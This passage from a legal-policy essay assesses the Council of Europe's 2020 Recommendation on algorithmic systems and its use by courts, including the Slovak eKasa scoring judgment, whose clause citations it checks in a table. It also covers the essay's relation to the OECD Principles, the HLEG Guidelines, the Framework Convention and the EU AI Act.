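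She could cite OECD Principle 1.3, which covers the information people need to challenge an outcome, to show that the idea has support well beyond Europe. But the principle isn't linked to a right that the court has to apply. The HLEG Guidelines would give her an expert opinion that such systems should be open to audit and that victims should have redress. That opinion would carry more weight if the ministry had publicly promised to follow the guidelines.

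A Dutch case suggests that the Convention can provide much of this protection without the Recommendation. In February 2020, two months before the Committee of Ministers adopted the Recommendation, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system for identifying people at higher risk of welfare fraud. The government had kept the risk model secret. The court held that the legislation violated Article 8, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. As Lane notes, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, had also raised discrimination and the right to social security in a submission to the court, but the judges dealt mainly with privacy. The Recommendation probably adds most on questions that such judgments leave open, including what a ministry should do before it signs a contract.

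A claimant in the EU may have a better argument than any of these. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling is binding because it interprets the GDPR, but it helps her only if the score largely determined the ministry's decision.

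### Is "binding" a misleading word?

Critics can fairly point out that the Recommendation uses "should" nearly throughout. One exception is A.1, under which member states "shall" refrain from violating human rights through algorithmic systems and "shall" develop laws that encourage everyone to respect those rights. States already had roughly these duties under the Convention. Defenders can therefore answer that the drafters chose their verbs with care, and that the use of "should" in the Recommendation cannot weaken states' binding obligations under the treaty.

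That answer is correct but incomplete, because only some of the "should" clauses describe what the Convention probably requires already, such as access to a court. Others are good policy, such as tax incentives for technology that promotes rights. The text does not mark which is which, so an advocate can present the whole document as law, and a reluctant ministry can dismiss all of it as advice. The wording for companies adds to the confusion. Under C.1.1 they "must" exercise due diligence, which sounds stricter than most of the wording for states, even though the UN Guiding Principles it is based on don't legally bind companies.

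Another weakness is that states report on themselves. Under point 9 of the main part, governments should regularly review what they have done and report on it at home and within the Committee of Ministers, but there is no deadline, outside inspector or penalty. The European Court of Human Rights can find violations of the Convention without relying on governments to report them. But nobody can bring a case there merely because a government never trained its procurement staff or published an assessment, so self-reporting is the only check on the parts of the Recommendation that go beyond the Convention.

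Enforcing these rights in court is also slow. Applicants have to go through the national courts first, and by then the harm is done. Thirteen years passed between the Turkish ruling against Tüm Bel Sen and the Grand Chamber's judgment, and a ministry could replace its fraud software several times in that period. Lane makes the related point that human rights law tends to develop in response to particular complaints, which leaves it unclear what states and companies should do in advance.

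National courts can be faster. The Dutch judgment on SyRI came about two years after campaigners sued. The Recommendation is also partly a response to the problem of delay, because an impact assessment is meant to find a violation before it happens. But this works only if governments carry out the assessments, and the Recommendation puts them under no more legal pressure to do so than the HLEG's checklist does.

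### Ethics washing

"Ethics washing" means adopting ethical principles to look responsible and delay binding rules. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in Mainz and a member of the HLEG, made this accusation against the group's work in an April 2019 article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, titled "Ethics washing made in Europe". He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and wrote that other members had pressed for softer language until only "critical concerns" remained. He thought industry had too much influence, and only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world.

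Karen Yeung, who sat on both the HLEG and MSI-AUT, drew a more constructive conclusion with Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna in the book chapter *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight: An End to Ethics Washing*. They argued that voluntary codes fail because companies are free to decide what counts as ethical and nobody enforces the codes. Human rights, they wrote, offer agreed standards and an established method for dealing with conflicts between them. Lane prefers rights for similar reasons, and adds that a focus on ethics may distract from the law.

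Ethics codes have some advantages over binding rights. They can cover conduct that is legal but still wrong, and experts can revise them far more quickly than states can amend a treaty. Lane accepts that ethical standards can partly make up for the slowness of human rights law. It is also hard to argue that the HLEG Guidelines served to prevent legislation, since the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later.

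The Recommendation contains no list of forbidden uses either, so Metzinger's main complaint applies to it. It does not fully meet Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna's call for independent bodies with the power to investigate and impose sanctions. Point 4, on supervisory authorities, mentions investigation but not sanctions, so whether those authorities can fine anyone depends on national law.

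## Who has used the Recommendation since 2020?

The fullest known use of the Recommendation by a court is in a Slovak case about shop receipts. Slovak law requires businesses to send every receipt in real time to a central tax database called eKasa. In September 2019, 33 members of parliament challenged parts of the law before the Constitutional Court. They objected mainly to a "unique identifier" for the buyer, which a receipt could include, arguing that the purchases linked to it could reveal a person's habits, health and religion. The government replied that the identifier was voluntary and wasn't personal data.

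On 10 November 2021, the Slovak Constitutional Court struck down the buyer's identifier and rejected the rest of the application (*Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky*, 2021). By then the case had raised a second issue, because the tax authority had told the court that it combined the receipts with other databases to score businesses for risk, and that inspectors used the scores. According to a case note from the University of Antwerp, the scoring system, AIS-R, uses machine learning to predict VAT fraud. The law on cash registers did not mention the scoring.

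The court held that the tax authority could not use eKasa data in this way until parliament passed a law allowing it. The judges reasoned that scoring people on their personal data interferes with their rights, even if nothing happens to them afterwards and even if an official makes the final decision about an inspection. An agency's managers can't authorise such an interference by themselves.

The court set out this bar on scoring in its reasons, not in its formal orders, so the Antwerp note overstates the outcome when it reports simply that the court "sided with the claimants". The bar is still more than a passing remark, because the judges upheld the rest of the system on the understanding that the tax authority would use the data only to check compliance with the cash register law.

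### Checking the court's references

In paragraphs 128 to 138, the court described the safeguards that a law on scoring would need. It cited the Recommendation in eight of these eleven paragraphs. In paragraph 128, it presented the Recommendation as a response to failures abroad, such as the Dutch SyRI system and the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020. In the other seven, it cited particular clauses, but a comparison with the text adopted by the Council of Europe shows that some were the wrong ones.

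| Paragraph | The court's point | Clause cited | Does the clause fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | Scoring can affect rights even without personal data | A.4 | Partly: A.4 lists the rights at risk, but A.6 covers non-personal data |
| 132 | The law must provide transparency, individual protection and collective supervision | B.4, B.5 | Yes |
| 133 | People must be told that an automated system influenced an authority's conduct | B.4 | Yes, especially B.4.2 |
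| 134 | The impact assessment must cover human rights as a whole | B.5.2 | Yes |
| 134 | The authority must document its tests and less intrusive alternatives | B.3, B.5 | Broadly |
| 135 | Trade secrets, intellectual property and system security do not justify withholding necessary information | B.5.2 | Partly: B.4.1 is closer, and neither mentions system security |
| 135 | Authorities must act responsibly when they buy a system | A.12 | Loosely: A.12 only says that such cases deserve particular attention |
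| 137 | The authority must document and log the system's use | A.3, A.4 | No: the court probably meant B.3 and B.4 |
| 138 | Independent bodies must offer effective, accessible remedies | A.4.5 | No such clause exists; B.4.5 fits |

The mistakes don't undermine the court's argument, since chapter B contains suitable clauses for the two references that fail outright. But they suggest that nobody checked the references very closely. For English readers, Husovec's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* (2021) reproduces the passage in machine translation, which mistranslates the less intrusive alternatives of paragraph 134 as "more environmentally friendly solutions".

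### Did the Recommendation change the result?

The Recommendation probably did not influence the court's main finding, that scoring needs a basis in statute. The judges explain that finding in paragraphs 119 to 124 without citing the Recommendation. They relied instead on the Slovak constitution, their own earlier case law, two older Strasbourg judgments and a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on automated checks of car number plates. They also used Opinion 1/15, in which the EU's Court of Justice examined the automated screening of air passengers.

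The court also had other support for several of the safeguards. For the three types in paragraph 132, it cited the German decision and Opinion 1/15 alongside the Recommendation. It had largely settled the question of secrecy thirty paragraphs earlier, using copyright, trade secrets and freedom of information law. The judges wrote that an authority could not rely on a contractor's rights to withhold a whole data protection impact assessment, and that they could imagine copyright in one mainly if it were written in verse. In paragraph 135, they cited the Recommendation as further support, introducing it with the word "likewise".

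The best evidence of the Recommendation's influence is in paragraph 134, where the court used it to say what an existing legal duty should involve. The GDPR already required the tax authority to assess the impact of eKasa on data protection. The court added that for automated scoring this assessment must consider the overall effect on human rights, and it cited only the Recommendation for that. It might have reached the same view without the Recommendation, because the GDPR's own test refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms".

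Neither Husovec's commentary on the judgment nor the Antwerp note lists the Recommendation among the main features of the case. Husovec emphasises that the Slovak constitution can protect people from scoring by public authorities more strongly than EU legislation does. The Antwerp note concentrates on the GDPR's rule about decisions based solely on automated processing. That rule seldom applies to tax audits, because they usually involve several officials, whereas the Slovak court's idea of "automated assessment" covers software that merely advises officials. The Recommendation also covers decisions that software has only aided, but the court did not cite it on this point.

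The safeguards are also hard to trace to one source because so many people recommend them. Jancat, for example, compared eleven EU countries and advised the Slovak legislature to ensure that automated decisions are transparent, non-discriminatory and open to human review, and that a particular public body is responsible for them.

### The court in Strasbourg

No judgment of the European Court of Human Rights appears to cite the Recommendation, although *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was an obvious opportunity. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police found pictures of his protest online, apparently identified him with facial recognition software, and arrested him a week later at an underground station. A Russian court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The European Court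 found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression.

The judgment quotes several international texts at length, including a UN report on protests, EU guidelines on police use of facial recognition, and a 1987 Committee of Ministers recommendation on police data. It also quotes the 2021 guidelines on facial recognition by the committee that oversees Convention 108, which the judges cited when they called the technology particularly intrusive. The Court was therefore willing to use Council of Europe soft law, even a text more than 35 years old, but it chose texts specifically about policing or facial recognition. The Recommendation mentions policing only briefly and has no section on facial recognition. This suggests that its breadth, which helps it cover new technologies, may make it less useful to judges when a more specialised text exists.

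The Registry, the administrative and legal staff of the European Court of Human Rights, knows about the Recommendation. Its background paper for a 2025 seminar of judges, *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the Recommendation among the relevant Council of Europe standards. The paper states that it does not bind the Court. Its summary of the Recommendation covers consultation, expertise, digital literacy and the environment, but leaves out impact assessments and the right to contest a decision, which are the provisions most likely to matter in a case.

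The European Court of Human Rights may have more opportunities to cite the Recommendation as cases about AI reach it. Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) predicts that the Court will develop its approach case by case, starting from its existing judgments. The Court could then use the Recommendation as a supporting source, though probably not as the starting point.

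### Other national courts

The Council of Europe's *Table of domestic caselaw based on the responses received on the questionnaire* (2025) gives a rough idea of what other national authorities have cited. It lists 19 decisions and opinions on AI from seven countries, mostly France and the Netherlands, with a column for references to international standards. None of the entries names the Recommendation, though four date from before April 2020 and could not have cited it. Most of the others name a different source, usually the Convention, or record no reference.

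This doesn't prove that the courts ignored it. For two cases, one from the Netherlands and one from the United Kingdom, the column contains only "Yes", with no source. The table also depends on what governments chose to report. It has no Slovak entries, so it omits the one judgment that clearly cites the Recommendation, and it could be missing others like it.

The table also shows why reasoning similar to the Recommendation's is weak evidence of its influence. In 2024 Greece's Council of State ruled, in the case of a civil engineer whose subsidy application an algorithm had rejected, that such decisions must explain the main stages of the calculation and the facts used in it. This is close to B.4.3 of the Recommendation, but the table records no reference to international standards. In 2019, before the Recommendation existed, Italy's Council of State had objected to an opaque algorithm for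 assigning teachers to schools. Administrative courts have long required officials to give reasons, and they can extend that rule to software without relying on the Recommendation.

One entry is a decision by the Dutch data protection authority, which found that the tax office's use of nationality to assess the risk of fraud in childcare benefit claims was discriminatory. The entry lists the Convention, the GDPR and the UN's covenant on civil and political rights as the decision's sources.

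### What governments and scholars have done with it

Some governments have at least circulated the text. By 8 May 2020, one month after its adoption, experts at Ukraine's broadcasting regulator had translated it into Ukrainian, which point 2 of the Recommendation calls for. A translation helps officials and lawyers find the text, but it is not evidence that any ministry has changed how it buys or tests software.

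Evidence of how governments have implemented the Recommendation should come from the reports they are supposed to make under point 9. But the Recommendation doesn't specify what a report should contain, so one country could count its new laws while another described its training courses, making the reports hard to compare. The 2025 table doesn't fill this gap, because it records court cases rather than government measures.

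Scholars have mainly compared the Recommendation with other standards, and Lane's 2022 study is the most substantial example. This research does not show that companies have followed the Recommendation.

### From recommendation to treaty

The Recommendation has had more visible successors within the Council of Europe. In October 2020 its Parliamentary Assembly called for human rights impact assessments of AI in policing and criminal justice, a public register of the systems in use, and judicial review. In March 2021 the Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on the risks of automated decisions about social benefits, which the Slovak court cited next to the Recommendation. In 2023 the Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent official within the organisation, again asked states to assess AI systems before using them.

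The Commissioner had already published similar recommendations in May 2019, almost a year before the Committee of Ministers adopted the Recommendation. Texts from the same organisation, based on the same Convention, were likely to overlap, so the overlap doesn't show that one led to the next.

The most important of these later texts is the Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers set up a committee to study a possible legal framework in 2019, while MSI-AUT was still at work, so the Recommendation cannot have prompted the project. In its feasibility study of December 2020, the new committee took account of the Recommendation as existing soft law and concluded that a suitable framework would probably combine binding and non-binding instruments. The treaty's explanatory report also lists the Recommendation, along with the OECD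 Principles, among the texts that inspired the negotiators. This is good evidence that the negotiators considered the Recommendation, but it does not show that any particular article came from it.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. According to the European Court of Human Rights, ten parties signed that day, including the United States and the EU. A signature alone does not bind a state to the whole treaty. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

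Some of the treaty's content resembles the Recommendation. People affected by a system should get enough information to contest decisions it made or substantially informed, and states must have procedures for assessing risks to human rights. In November 2024 the committee that drafted the treaty also adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for such assessments. B.5.1 of the Recommendation had called for states to develop this kind of guidance together, but the drafters said HUDERIA was meant to support the treaty.

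The treaty gives states more flexibility over companies than the Recommendation does. Each state can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private firms or address the risks those firms create in some other way. The Recommendation could be ambitious because it was not binding, and it has a chapter on what companies should do.

The treaty also replaces the Recommendation's central term, "algorithmic systems", with "artificial intelligence systems", which it defines in almost the same words as the OECD did in 2023. A government could therefore argue that the treaty does not cover a fixed-rule program such as the housing-aid calculator. The Council of Europe (2026) was still using the newer term in a handbook printed in April 2026, which follows its introduction with a chapter on the technical concepts behind AI systems.

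### How the other two texts have fared

The OECD's definition of an AI system is probably the part of its work that others have adopted most widely. Like the Framework Convention, the EU's AI Act uses a very similar definition, and a recital to the Act says that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. This is stronger evidence of influence than most citations, because anyone can compare the wording. But it doesn't show that the principles were influential, because the definition helps to decide which systems a law covers, not what their operators owe to the people affected.

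Authorities outside Europe have also cited the OECD AI Principles, including Colombia's in 2025. Colombia belongs to the OECD but not to the Council of Europe, so its officials had an institutional reason to turn to the OECD's text first. The citation shows that they considered the Principles relevant, but not that the Principles changed a decision.

The HLEG Guidelines have the best-documented effect on binding law, even though no government had to approve them. Recital 27 of the AI Act lists their seven principles and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. A recital explains a law without creating duties, so the stronger evidence is the Commission's statement, when it proposed the Act in April 2021, that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. Several of those requirements, including human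 oversight, transparency and robustness, are now legal obligations in the Act. Nobody has so clearly identified the Recommendation as a source of binding law.

The AI Act does not name the Recommendation. This may reflect institutional habit more than a judgment on its quality, since the Commission had convened the HLEG and had its guidelines at hand. The Recommendation may still have influenced Article 27, which requires public bodies and some companies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. In 2020, the Recommendation had asked states to make such assessments mandatory, but the HLEG had already proposed them in 2019, so the article could draw on either text or both.
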